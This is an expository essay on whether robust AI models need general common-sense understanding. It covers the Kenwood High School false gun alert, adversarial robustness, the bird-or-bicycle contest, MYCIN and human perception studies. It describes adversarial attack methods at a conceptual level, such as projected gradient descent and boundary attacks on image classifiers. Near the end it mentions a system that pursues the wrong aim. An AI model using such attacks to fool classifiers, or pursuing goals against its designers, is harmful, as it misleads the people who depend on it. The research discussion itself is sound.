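# Whether robust AI models need general common-sense understanding across vision, sound and language

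## What robustness and common-sense understanding mean

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs differ from its training data, whether by chance or because someone is trying to make the model err. Researchers disagree about what robustness requires. Some suspect that a model cannot do even a simple job robustly without the everyday knowledge a person brings to it, and that this knowledge has to come from sight, hearing and language together. If so, engineers cannot build robust AI until they have general AI; otherwise, they may be able to make narrow systems robust without it.

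On 20 October 2025, Omnilert software that searches security-camera video for guns raised a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Maryland. It flagged Taki Allen, a student who was holding an empty bag of Doritos while he waited with friends for a lift home after football practice. Three safety officials cancelled the alert within about two minutes, according to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). The principal missed the cancellation, as The Baltimore Banner reported, and contacted the school's police officer. Armed police arrived, handcuffed Allen and searched him, as Tsui and Sottile describe in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*.

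Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) describes how detectors of this type label each object in a video frame, such as a dog, a person or a possible gun, and send the likely guns to people for checking. A person at the scene would also know that practice had just ended, that the boy was standing with his teammates, and that hungry teenagers hold crisps much more often than guns. One possible explanation for the error is that the detector lacked this kind of knowledge. Another is that its training data had too few pictures of hands around shiny bags, in which case adding more would fix the problem.

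The incident cannot settle the matter, and its cause is disputed. Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand triggered the alert, not the bag, while the company blamed the lighting on the bag. Omnilert's own reviewers also erred by approving the image before it went to the school, according to the students' lawsuit, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025) records another false alarm, in which a detector flagged a student's clarinet as a gun.

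### Three demands that share one name

"Robustness" refers to several quite different things, usually divided by intent. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), an analysis of robustness standards under the European Union's AI Act, sorts the literature into adversarial and natural robustness. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) also distinguishes deliberate changes to an input from changes such as sensor noise, weather or drift over time. This section splits adversarial robustness further, because a model that no small change can fool meets a very different standard from one that nothing can fool. A program that sorts photographs into "cow" and "no cow" will illustrate each kind of robustness.

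A natural distribution shift is a difference between training data and real inputs that nobody created deliberately. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reserve the term for unmodified images. For example, a model trained mostly on photographs of cows in pastures might be given a photograph of a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial labelling service on photographs of cows in both settings. It returned "cow" with 99% confidence for a cow in an alpine pasture, but its top labels for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and not "cow".

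They then measured the effect with wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. After training on images from ten camera sites, their classifier misclassified 19% of new images from those sites and 41% of images from nine other sites in the same region with the same species. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate still more than doubled at the other sites, so the background was probably not the only cause.

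A bounded perturbation is a change to an input that stays within a stated mathematical limit. For example, suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cow in a pasture. An attacker may then shift each colour value of each pixel by at most 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, one of the limits that Taori and colleagues used. The altered photograph looks the same to a person. The attacker chooses the shifts to mislead the classifier as much as possible, and the classifier must still output "cow" for every shift within the limit.

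An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that people label confidently and the model gets wrong. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest between attackers and defenders based on this definition, counting an image only if every human judge gave it the same label. The attacker may alter pixels, rotate the picture, or search through photographs, such as ones of a cow on a boat or in a knitted jumper, until the model gets one wrong. The Kenwood image would probably not qualify, since the people who looked at it disagreed.

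A classifier that meets the unrestricted demand also meets the other two, as long as the pictures are unambiguous. It handles both the beach cow and the pasture cow with its pixels nudged. Brown and colleagues let a model abstain on odd inputs, which weakens this implication a little. Robustness to natural shift and robustness to bounded perturbations do not guarantee each other. No change of two colour steps turns a pasture into a beach, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the general point that natural variation often exceeds any such limit. A classifier could also do well at every new farm and still fail on pixel patterns that no camera would produce.

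Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and often found little or no transfer from robustness on altered images to robustness on unaltered ones. Among the exceptions were models trained against bounded attacks, which did better on small changes between neighbouring video frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted (a margin called effective robustness). Brown and colleagues point out that even among deliberate attacks, a defence against small pixel changes does not protect against small rotations.

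The demands also differ in how people determine the correct label. A photograph altered by a bounded perturbation keeps the label of the original. An unrestricted example may have no original, so people have to look at the picture and label it using what they know about cows, boats and jumpers. The argument that robustness needs common sense is therefore most plausible for the unrestricted demand and least plausible for bounded perturbations.

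### Ordinary risk and worst-case risk

Most training aims to make a model right on average. Write $x$ for an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ for its correct label. $D$ is the distribution that these pairs come from, roughly the mix of labelled photographs that the model will meet. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $L(\theta, x, y)$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output on $x$ is when the right answer is $y$. The ordinary risk is the expected value, or long-run average, of the loss:

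$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an attacker alter the input first:

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds to the input, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may choose from. In the cow example, $S$ contains every pattern that shifts each colour value by at most two steps. The maximum selects the most harmful permitted change for each photograph separately, and the expectation averages over photographs. So $\rho$ is a worst case over changes but an average over inputs.

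Ordinary risk and worst-case risk can differ widely. A hypothetical classifier gets 95 of 100 photographs right, but for 60 of those 95, some permitted change would make it err. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its ordinary risk is 0.05 and its worst-case risk is 0.65. Researchers usually report these results as a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 35%.

Adversarial training is the attempt to choose $\theta$ so that $\rho(\theta)$ is as small as possible. It alternates two steps:

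1. The training program attacks its own current model. The usual method, projected gradient descent, works out which way to move each pixel to raise the loss, moves every pixel a little that way, pulls the result back inside the permitted limit if it has strayed, and repeats.
2. The program adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered photograph, keeping the original label "cow".

Then it moves on to more photographs and attacks the updated model, so the attacks keep pace with the defence.

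This protects a model only if the attack in step 1 comes close to the true maximum. Nobody can be sure that it does, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and found peaks of very similar height. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that a rare, much higher peak could still exist. The set $S$ also has to contain the changes that matter. A tiny $\rho$ for two-step colour shifts does not guarantee that the model can handle rotations or beach scenes.

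The formula fits bounded perturbations much better than it fits the other demands. Under natural shift, $D$ itself changes, so the formula averages over the wrong photographs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* adapts the formula by replacing $x+\delta$ with $G(x,\delta)$, a "model of natural variation" that applies a natural transformation to the photograph. For unrestricted examples, nobody knows how to write down the permitted set. It would contain every picture that people agree shows a cow, and we would have to ask people whether a given picture belongs.

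### Common-sense understanding

Common-sense understanding is the everyday knowledge of objects, people, causes and purposes that lets a person make sense of unfamiliar situations. The computer scientist Ernest Davis puts the level at what a typical seven-year-old knows about the world. That includes a rough understanding of physics, such as that a pen will fall if it rolls off a table, and of what people want and intend. It also includes the fact that people play cards for fun, but not specialist knowledge such as the rules of bridge.

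Seeing relies on common-sense knowledge more than one might expect. In a photograph of a bathroom, people recognise a half-hidden bottle or facecloth partly from the basin and bath around it, and would struggle to name the same patch on its own. But surroundings can also mislead, as they seem to have done with the beach cow. A person uses the scene as a clue but also knows when to disregard it, because a cow on a beach is unusual but possible. A model can learn the clue from statistical association alone, so if understanding means anything more than that, it has to include some grasp of how reliable the clue is.

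Test scores do not show which of these a model has. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a classifier that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays, based on work by DeGrave and colleagues. Its positive and negative training images came from different collections, and it learned to use differences between them, including the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It scored very well in testing but less well on images from elsewhere. Vandenburgh compares relying on such a model to reading the time off a stopped clock that happens to be right.

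On Vandenburgh's account, a reliable model gives a high share of right answers, while a trustworthy one also gets them from the right features and would still get them in slightly different circumstances. That ties robustness to some understanding of the task, but not yet to *general* understanding, since a hospital could remove this particular shortcut by cropping the shoulders out of every image.

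### The label "AI-complete"

Researchers informally call tasks that seem to need general intelligence "AI-complete". *AI-Complete*, by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, defines a problem as AI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating artificial general intelligence. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term, and histories cite Mallery's *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988) as the source for this. The term is modeled on "NP-complete", the name for a family of mathematical problems so closely connected that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

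AI-completeness is named by analogy with NP-completeness, but it has competing proposals instead of an exact definition. Roman Yampolskiy suggested that a problem is AI-complete if humans can solve it and an efficient algorithm can convert every other AI problem into it. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, built a model of computation that includes a human and used it to classify problems. Most people who use the term mean only that a problem is very hard in a certain way.

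The term "AI-complete" also has a poor record as a forecast. Lists of AI-complete problems have included machine translation, which large language models now do. Either translation never needed general intelligence, or these models have a good deal of it, and without an agreed definition the term doesn't help decide which. The term may also apply only to the harder version of a task, which is the version at issue in the dispute about robustness. Sorting cows from other things at 95% accuracy in familiar pastures is plainly not AI-complete, but sorting them without error in any picture might be.

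### The necessity claim and the sufficiency claim

The necessity claim is that a model cannot be robust, even on one narrow task, without general common-sense understanding. The sufficiency claim is that a model with enough general capability (competence across many kinds of task) will be robust without separate work on robustness. Either claim can be true without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both link robustness to generality.

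Suppose every narrow gun detector eventually mistakes some harmless object for a gun, and only general models, which can also explain what teenagers do after football practice, can avoid this. Suppose also that an attacker can still make a general model report a gun by printing a pattern on a jacket, until engineers train the model against such patterns. General understanding would then be necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

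Suppose general models withstand the printed patterns with no special training, and a rival firm gets the same results from a small detector by training it on a vast set of pictures, some of them altered, of things in people's hands. The small detector has no information about schools, football or lunch. The sufficiency claim would then be true and the necessity claim false.

In principle, one robust narrow model would refute the necessity claim, and one very capable model that is easy to fool would refute the sufficiency claim. But defenders can dispute either counterexample by replying that the narrow model has survived only bounded attacks and is not really robust, or that the fragile model is not yet capable enough. A fair test has to specify in advance which standard of robustness it uses and how much capability is supposed to be enough.

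### Broad knowledge and knowledge from several senses

Models now get most of their broad knowledge from pretraining, in which developers train a model on a large, general collection of data before adapting it to a particular job with a smaller one. Beery and colleagues did this on a modest scale when they adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to classify wildlife. Their classifier still misclassified 41% of images from new sites.

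A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of input, such as images, sound and text. In training it can learn connections between them, for instance that the word "clarinet", the look of a clarinet and its sound go together.

The claim that robustness needs knowledge from several senses is stronger than the claim that it needs broad knowledge. Text alone could teach a model that pupils carry clarinets to band practice, for example, and perhaps so could enough school video without any text. The stronger claim is true only if some of the knowledge robustness needs can't be learned from any single kind of data, however much of it there is. It could easily turn out that robustness needs broad knowledge but that the source of that knowledge makes no difference.

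Learning about the world through several senses is also different from having several sensors when the model is in use. A detector with a microphone might pick up the crackle of a crisp bag, and this extra evidence about one scene could help even a model with very little general knowledge. An experiment that adds sound to a vision model has to distinguish between these two benefits.

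## The view that robustness on any task needs general understanding

Defenders of the necessity claim have to explain why a model that only sorts pictures of cows would need to know about anything else. No single author sets out the whole argument, but parts of it go back at least to 1960, and together they run roughly like this:

1. A model in use can meet any input. Nobody can list in advance everything that a camera might see or that an attacker might hold up in front of it.
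2. A model can do well in training by relying on shortcuts, cues that accompany the right answer in the training data without making it right. Every shortcut gives the wrong answer on some other input.
3. When a familiar cue turns up in an unfamiliar setting, only knowledge of what things are can show whether to trust it.
4. That knowledge reaches far beyond the task. Anyone who knows what a cow is also knows something about animals, fields, paint and practical jokes.

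If all four premises are true, the necessity claim follows.

The premise that inputs are open-ended restates the unrestricted demand. It is false for bounded perturbations, so the argument has no force there.

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives an example of how shortcuts fail. A simple neural network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, such as 0010 and 1010, and so end in zero. The network then copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it typically returns 1110. "Copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and write a zero" fit the training data equally well, and the network learned the second rule. People see the intended rule at once, but they don't need to know anything about the world to do so. They only have to treat all four digits alike, and an engineer could build that into the network. The example therefore supports the claim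 that models learn shortcuts that fail on new inputs, but it counts slightly against the claim that only knowledge of the world can expose those shortcuts.

This argument depends mostly on the claim that only general understanding can make a model robust. A developer who finds a shortcut can also remove it by adding training pictures, cropping out the background or letting the model decline to answer. Defenders reply that each repair removes one shortcut and there are always others. Critics can answer that a model needs just enough repairs that nobody finds the next shortcut. Who is right depends on how hard people look for shortcuts, so a proper test needs determined attackers.

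### Bird or bicycle?

In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which a model receives a picture and returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get the model's full code and parameters and may submit any picture they like. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) mentions photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of image generators. At least three human reviewers check each picture. The model loses if it returns "bicycle" for even one picture that all the reviewers are certain shows a bird, or the reverse.

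A model is not penalized for abstaining on an attacker's picture. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules require each entry to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, with no mistakes among them. An entry must also withstand every previously submitted attack. The first entry to survive for 90 days while a prize is offered for breaking it would win half the prize pool. Attackers would share the other half.

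Brown and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. They wanted one where people can reliably label any picture and existing models already get perfect scores on ordinary test pictures. They also wanted to rule out tasks that a programmer could solve by hand, such as reversing a string of letters. If a model fails at their task, the failure can't be blamed on vague categories or a general inability to tell the two classes apart.

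"Unrestricted Adversarial Examples" never says that telling birds from bicycles takes common sense or any knowledge of the wider world, only that people can do it. The paper is also fairly hopeful, and explicitly rejects the idea that researchers can make no progress against arbitrary inputs. Its contest therefore neither assumed nor ruled out that robustness needs general understanding. A small classifier trained only on birds and bicycles would have been an excellent counterexample to that claim if it had withstood attacks for 90 days.

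Brown and colleagues also estimate how few of all possible pictures a bounded attack can reach. They count pictures of 229 by 229 pixels with 256 possible values per pixel, and let each pixel take at most 32 values around each of 40,152 test photographs. The share is at most

$$\frac{40152 \times 32^{229^2}}{256^{229^2}} \approx 10^{-47354}$$

The paper gives one in $10^{4494}$, which looks like an arithmetic error. Either way, the share is practically zero. But the comparison exaggerates how many options an attacker has, because nearly all possible pictures are meaningless static, which the reviewers would reject.

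Before the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One rotated and shifted pictures. Another used trial and error to find pixel changes that made the model answer wrongly, with a limit on how much each pixel could change. The "boundary attack" started with a picture the model got wrong and moved it step by step towards a correctly labelled one, while keeping the model's answer wrong. The scores below are percentages of correct answers after each model set aside the fifth of the pictures it was least sure about.

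| Model | Clean pictures | Rotations and shifts | Per-pixel attack | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | 100 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary network trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| LLR adversarial training, December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The network with the broader training set did much better on rotations than the one trained only on birds and bicycles. It also did better on common corruptions such as noise and blur, scoring 99.2% against 74.6%. The broader training made no useful difference against the pixel attacks. Two networks are a small sample, and they may have differed in other ways. Still, the best entries got their scores from forms of adversarial training, which gives a model no new facts.

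Passing the warm-up is not much evidence against the claim that robustness needs general understanding, because the entrants knew the attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues had warned that tricks would pass the warm-up, and they built a model to show this. It added random noise to each picture and rounded its output to 0 or 1. This stopped both pixel attacks by hiding the signals they rely on, but it would not have helped with a new photograph of an unusual bird.

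After the perfect score of December 2019, the organisers said they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. They do not appear to have launched it, so nobody knows how long the entry would have held up against people who could submit any picture.

### What odd pictures require

Suppose an attacker photographs a bicycle with birds painted all over its frame. A person easily labels it a bicycle, because they know that a picture of a thing is not the thing itself and that people decorate their bicycles.

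A peacock facing the camera with its tail spread forms a large disc, with feathers running out from the centre like spokes. Knowing that peacocks do this helps a person recognise the bird, but they could also recognise it by its head and feet.

The next example is a bicycle hanging from a branch, where most training pictures would have a bird. A person knows that somebody must have hung it there and that its location doesn't change what it is. The last example is a heron that a sculptor has welded from handlebars and chains. Here a person needs to know about sculpture and guess whether the question is about what the object is made of or what it represents.

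The painted bicycle and the welded heron are the best examples for the necessity claim because they require knowledge that has little to do with birds or bicycles. The contest would have rejected both. Its reviewers had to discard any picture that depicted the other class, even as a toy or a drawing, and the main object had to be real, whole, unobstructed and at least half the size of the image. Brown and Olsson say they would also discard a picture of a bird riding a bicycle. They wanted to make the contest as easy as possible for the defenders.

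The contest's rules would still allow the peacock, and the hanging bicycle if no leaves covered it. To label these, a model mainly needs to know what birds and bicycles look like from many angles and in many places. That is a lot of knowledge, but it is specific to the task, and a large enough collection of pictures might supply it. No rules keep toy guns, film posters and drawings on T-shirts away from a gun detector in a school, so the case for general knowledge is stronger there than in the contest.

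### A box in a pen and a misheard name

The argument has an older version for language. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, considers the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story where little John has been looking for his toy box. In English a pen can be a writing tool or a playpen, and many languages have different words for the two. Readers choose the playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could do the same, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

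Neighbouring words don't always show which meaning of "pen" is intended. A program that uses "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means a writing tool will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly. Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation, proposed in 1949 that a large enough stretch of surrounding text would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text.

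His colleagues first suggested giving the machine that knowledge too. He answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he thought absurd. People know indefinitely many facts because they infer them as needed. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, without having memorised either fact. Masterman (1959) had already answered an earlier version of the argument. She maintained that reasonably idiomatic automatic translation was feasible, and proposed looking for features that his difficult sentences had in common instead of treating each as a separate problem.

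Large language models now handle Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen easily, after training on something close to a universal encyclopedia. He was wrong about what a machine could do, but he may have been right that the task requires broad knowledge. The models' success shows that such knowledge is enough for sentences like this one, but not that it is necessary.

Bar-Hillel also granted that a whole article might contain no sentence of this kind. Such sentences would barely affect an average score. He concluded that translation software needed a human editor as long as they occurred at all, which is much closer to a worst-case standard than to an average one.

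The same argument applies to sound. At normal speed, "recognise speech" is hard to tell from "wreck a nice beach", so a listener relies on what the speaker is likely to be talking about. Brown and colleagues describe a home assistant that mishears a name and sends a private message to the wrong person. Someone who knew the household might work out the intended recipient from the message itself. But the assistant could also ask, which would only require it to recognise when it might have misheard. Abstaining when unsure is therefore the simplest way for a system to be robust without general understanding. However, models often assign high confidence to blatant errors, so a narrow system would first need to estimate its own uncertainty reliably.

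### From MYCIN to GPT-2

Researchers had a similar worry about the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that apply a specialist's rules within one field. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought these programs lacked knowledge that practically every person has. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he calls them brittle, meaning they are hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually don't recognise their own limits.

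His main example is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. In its own field, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But if a doctor entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before that. MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but it did not represent death.

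McCarthy's *COMMON SENSE KNOWLEDGE* (1984), part of the same lecture, lists what else MYCIN lacked. It could not represent two simultaneous processes, such as an antibiotic working while the patient loses fluid. It had no information about people, for instance that a patient may refuse a foul-tasting medicine until someone explains why it matters. But McCarthy doesn't say that MYCIN needed everything on the list, and he thinks facts about how objects move in space are probably unimportant for its job.

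McCarthy also says that MYCIN does reasonably well if its user has common sense, since a doctor knows to treat the diarrhoea as well. His draft *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983) says more generally that many useful programs need little common sense, but until programs have some, a person must judge whether a given program is usable in a given situation. This is weaker than the claim that robustness on any task needs general understanding, because it allows a narrow program to be safe when a sensible person supervises it. Such supervision can fail, as it did at Kenwood High School, where armed police came even though safety officials had cancelled the gun alert.

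In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2022) come closer to the necessity claim. They describe brittleness as a failure to produce reasonable results on problems just outside a system's expertise. They find it in modern neural networks as much as in the old expert systems, with driverless cars as a prominent example. But they accept that a program that only plays chess may not need common sense, because its whole world is a board and some pieces. So their argument applies only to tasks with open-ended inputs.

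They also deny that stored facts are enough for common sense, which they define as the ability to use everyday experience effectively in pursuit of ordinary goals. People use it mostly when something unexpected interrupts a routine. If robustness requires common sense in this sense, only a full agent could be robust, because a bird-or-bicycle classifier has no goals or routine. That seems too strong, since labelling a picture of a bird hardly requires having goals.

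Marcus makes the boldest claim, that there is no hope of robust intelligence without "deep understanding". He predicts that systems which don't reason over detailed internal models of the world will "forever resemble GPT-2", a 2019 language model that wrote fluent but unreliable text. Marcus uses "internal model" to mean something like a record of where things are and who knows what, which the system updates as things happen. GPT-2 seemed to have no such record. When a story had someone leave clothes at the dry cleaner's and then asked where the clothes were, GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". When given a problem in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, it gave the total as seventeen.

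Later models routinely answer questions like these correctly. They can also discuss the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, which Marcus used as an example of what sophisticated reasoning should handle. These models are still neural networks that learn mainly from enormous amounts of data, whereas he had recommended combining networks with symbolic reasoning and a large store of explicit knowledge. Contrary to his expectation, such failures did not persist without that change of design. His remark that more data alone would probably not solve the problem is harder to judge, because developers have also added other kinds of training and, often, external tools.

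Marcus's central claim, that robustness requires internal models, may survive in a different form if newer networks succeed because training gave them internal models that nobody designed. Marcus considers this reply for game-playing systems and rejects it because those systems transfer poorly to new circumstances. That argument is weaker for models that transfer well. But if any success can count as proof of a hidden internal model, no evidence could refute the claim. His warning that we can't count on such systems when circumstances depart from their training is easier to test, and a model answering a question about frogs does not refute it.

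Marcus is also weak support for the necessity claim because his definition of robust AI already includes generality. He defines it as intelligence that applies what it knows reliably to a *wide range* of problems, as an ordinary adult does, so it is unsurprising that robustness in this sense needs general understanding. He also counts object classification and speech recognition as closed-ended tasks, where learning without human knowledge has worked well. But he seems less sure of this elsewhere. He describes a vision system that failed to recognise a school bus lying on its side on a snowy road, and predicts that systems which rely on labelled pictures alone will probably fail on unusual cases.

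He doubts that the knowledge must come from several senses. He doesn't think that adding perceptual input to GPT-2 would have given it the internal models it lacked, and he points out that blind children develop rich ones without visual input.

### Are people robust because they understand?

Part of human robustness comes from how researchers define a mistake, so people's wide knowledge of the world can't explain all of it. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, the correct label is whatever the reviewers unanimously choose, so they cannot be wrong. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that nobody could make an adversarial example for people under a definition like this. They instead count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label that people gave to the original, unaltered picture.

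The researchers gave ten networks an extra layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye, then altered pictures of cats, dogs, spiders, snakes, broccoli and cabbages to mislead all ten at once. The changes were visible, at 32 steps on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. Thirty-eight people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns that interrupts further processing, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

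On average, people made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with the originals. The alteration might have made the pictures harder to see, so the researchers also tested pictures with the same pattern added upside down. People did better on those, but the effect was uneven. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 22 of 35 people did worse with the real attack than with the upside-down one. In another test, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the answer the alteration targeted more often than chance.

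People generally saw through the alterations when they had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. With more time, later stages of vision can send signals back to earlier ones, which may make people truly more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable to other pictures, which researchers can't find using networks that lack this feedback.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two versions of the same photograph. For example, they might see two pictures of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and choose which looked more like a cat. People's choices matched the networks' classifications roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than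 chance.

People still showed some bias when no colour value had changed by more than two steps. In the omelette experiment, they chose the answer the attack was designed to produce on 52% of trials at that size, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that wasn't used to design the attack gave that answer on 85.3%. When people had to label a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps. So people do pick up these patterns, but the effect is far too weak to make them call a cat a truck.

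Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. People have richer experience than any set of labelled photographs provides, and they use vision for much more than naming things. Both reasons fit the view that broad knowledge protects people. Human vision may also represent objects in three dimensions more explicitly, and it has feedback connections that most image classifiers lack. Engineers might be able to build those features into a narrow system without giving it common sense. If networks go wrong because they use faint patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people, fixing the problem may also have little to do with world knowledge.

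Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced far larger effects by designing their image changes with adversarially trained networks. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. At the largest permitted change, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Changes designed with an ordinary network had hardly any effect. Looking longer didn't help people much, at least between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the result doesn't depend on an extremely brief glimpse.

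The changes were not small by the standards of the field. Gaziv and colleagues limit the total change to the picture rather than the change to each pixel. If spread evenly, the largest change they allow would shift every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, ten times the two-step limit, and the attack can concentrate the change where it has the most effect. People also needed about twice as much change as the adversarially trained networks did for the same disruption.

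It is also unclear whether such an attack fools people. If it adds a faint dog to a picture of a frog, a person who reports a dog may be right. *L-WISE* (2024) used similar changes to help people recognise difficult pictures. In one of its examples, the changes appear to have added another whole antelope to the foreground.

Results in this area depend a good deal on experimental design. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can reliably guess how a machine will label a picture that fools it. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found this agreement weak. It seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, and it fell almost to chance once they controlled which pictures and answers people could choose from. People are also good at spotting altered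 pictures. *SCOOTER* (2025) tested six kinds of unrestricted attack on 346 people, and none produced changes that went unnoticed.

People and networks differ in the mistakes they make even when people see a picture for only a fraction of a second. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, showed people ordinary, noisy and blurred photographs for between 8 and 267 milliseconds and compared their mistakes with those of ten networks. People cannot reason about a scene in an instant, so if understanding is what separates them from networks, hurried people should go wrong on the same pictures as the networks. But on a scale from 0 (no more shared mistakes than chance) to 1 (complete agreement), the overlap never rose above 0.4, the level that earlier studies had found with longer viewing.

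Much of the difference therefore seems to arise in the first moments of vision, before people have time to reason about whether a cow is likely to be on a beach. This is a problem for the idea that people are robust because they reason about what they see. A defender of that idea can reply that a lifetime of experience has shaped those early stages too. Also, Klein and colleagues measured which pictures people get wrong, not how well people resist an attack.

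In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that led two robust, adversarially trained networks to different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two answers, with ten people judging each picture. The four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other people matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

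The 50% figure is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. Each picture sets two networks against each other, so every human answer agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over all four networks must be 50%. One network could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, allow a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

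Adversarial training evidently leaves a gap between how networks and people categorize things, but common sense is only one possible way to close it. Reznik and colleagues suggest a narrower one, training classifiers to model what the pictures in each category look like as well as how to tell the categories apart. They also raise the possibility that people have hidden weaknesses. An attacker can search a network directly for inputs that make it fail, but nobody can do that to a human brain, so people may look more robust than they are.

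## The view that robustness will come with general capability

Whether or not robustness requires general understanding, some researchers expect it to arrive with general capability, without separate work. This is the sufficiency claim.

### Who has held this view

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that people in AI safety have often assumed that more capable models will also withstand deliberate attacks. FAR.AI disputes the assumption and doesn't name anyone who holds it. The safety researcher Rohin Shah expressed it in a 2020 podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, where he predicted that developers would train bigger image classifiers on more data and that adversarial examples would "mostly go away".

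Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar guess on the same podcast. He expected larger models, adversarial training and a few other clever ideas to produce robust image classifiers "in 5 or 10 years at the latest", or by 2030. His prediction is weaker than the sufficiency claim because it relies partly on adversarial training, which is separate work on robustness. It also covers only bounded perturbations, and Shah pointed out that a real adversary would probably not stick to small changes.

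Neither thought capability would fix everything people call robustness. Shlegeris expected the rest of the world to solve capability problems, but he was not very optimistic that existing kinds of technique could ensure that a system's goals match its designers' goals in every situation. A system could recognise every cow correctly and still pursue the wrong aim. However, both thought work on image classifiers would help with goals too, and Shlegeris said he would be very pessimistic about goals if classifiers were still fragile in about ten years.

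Adam Gleave, then a PhD student at Berkeley, held a milder view about AI safety problems in general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, recorded in 2019, he objected to arguments that a problem must be hard because nobody knows how to solve it yet. He said researchers would have much better AI techniques by the time they needed the solution. Nobody knew how to make a machine model human preferences, but the same was true of many other things humans do.

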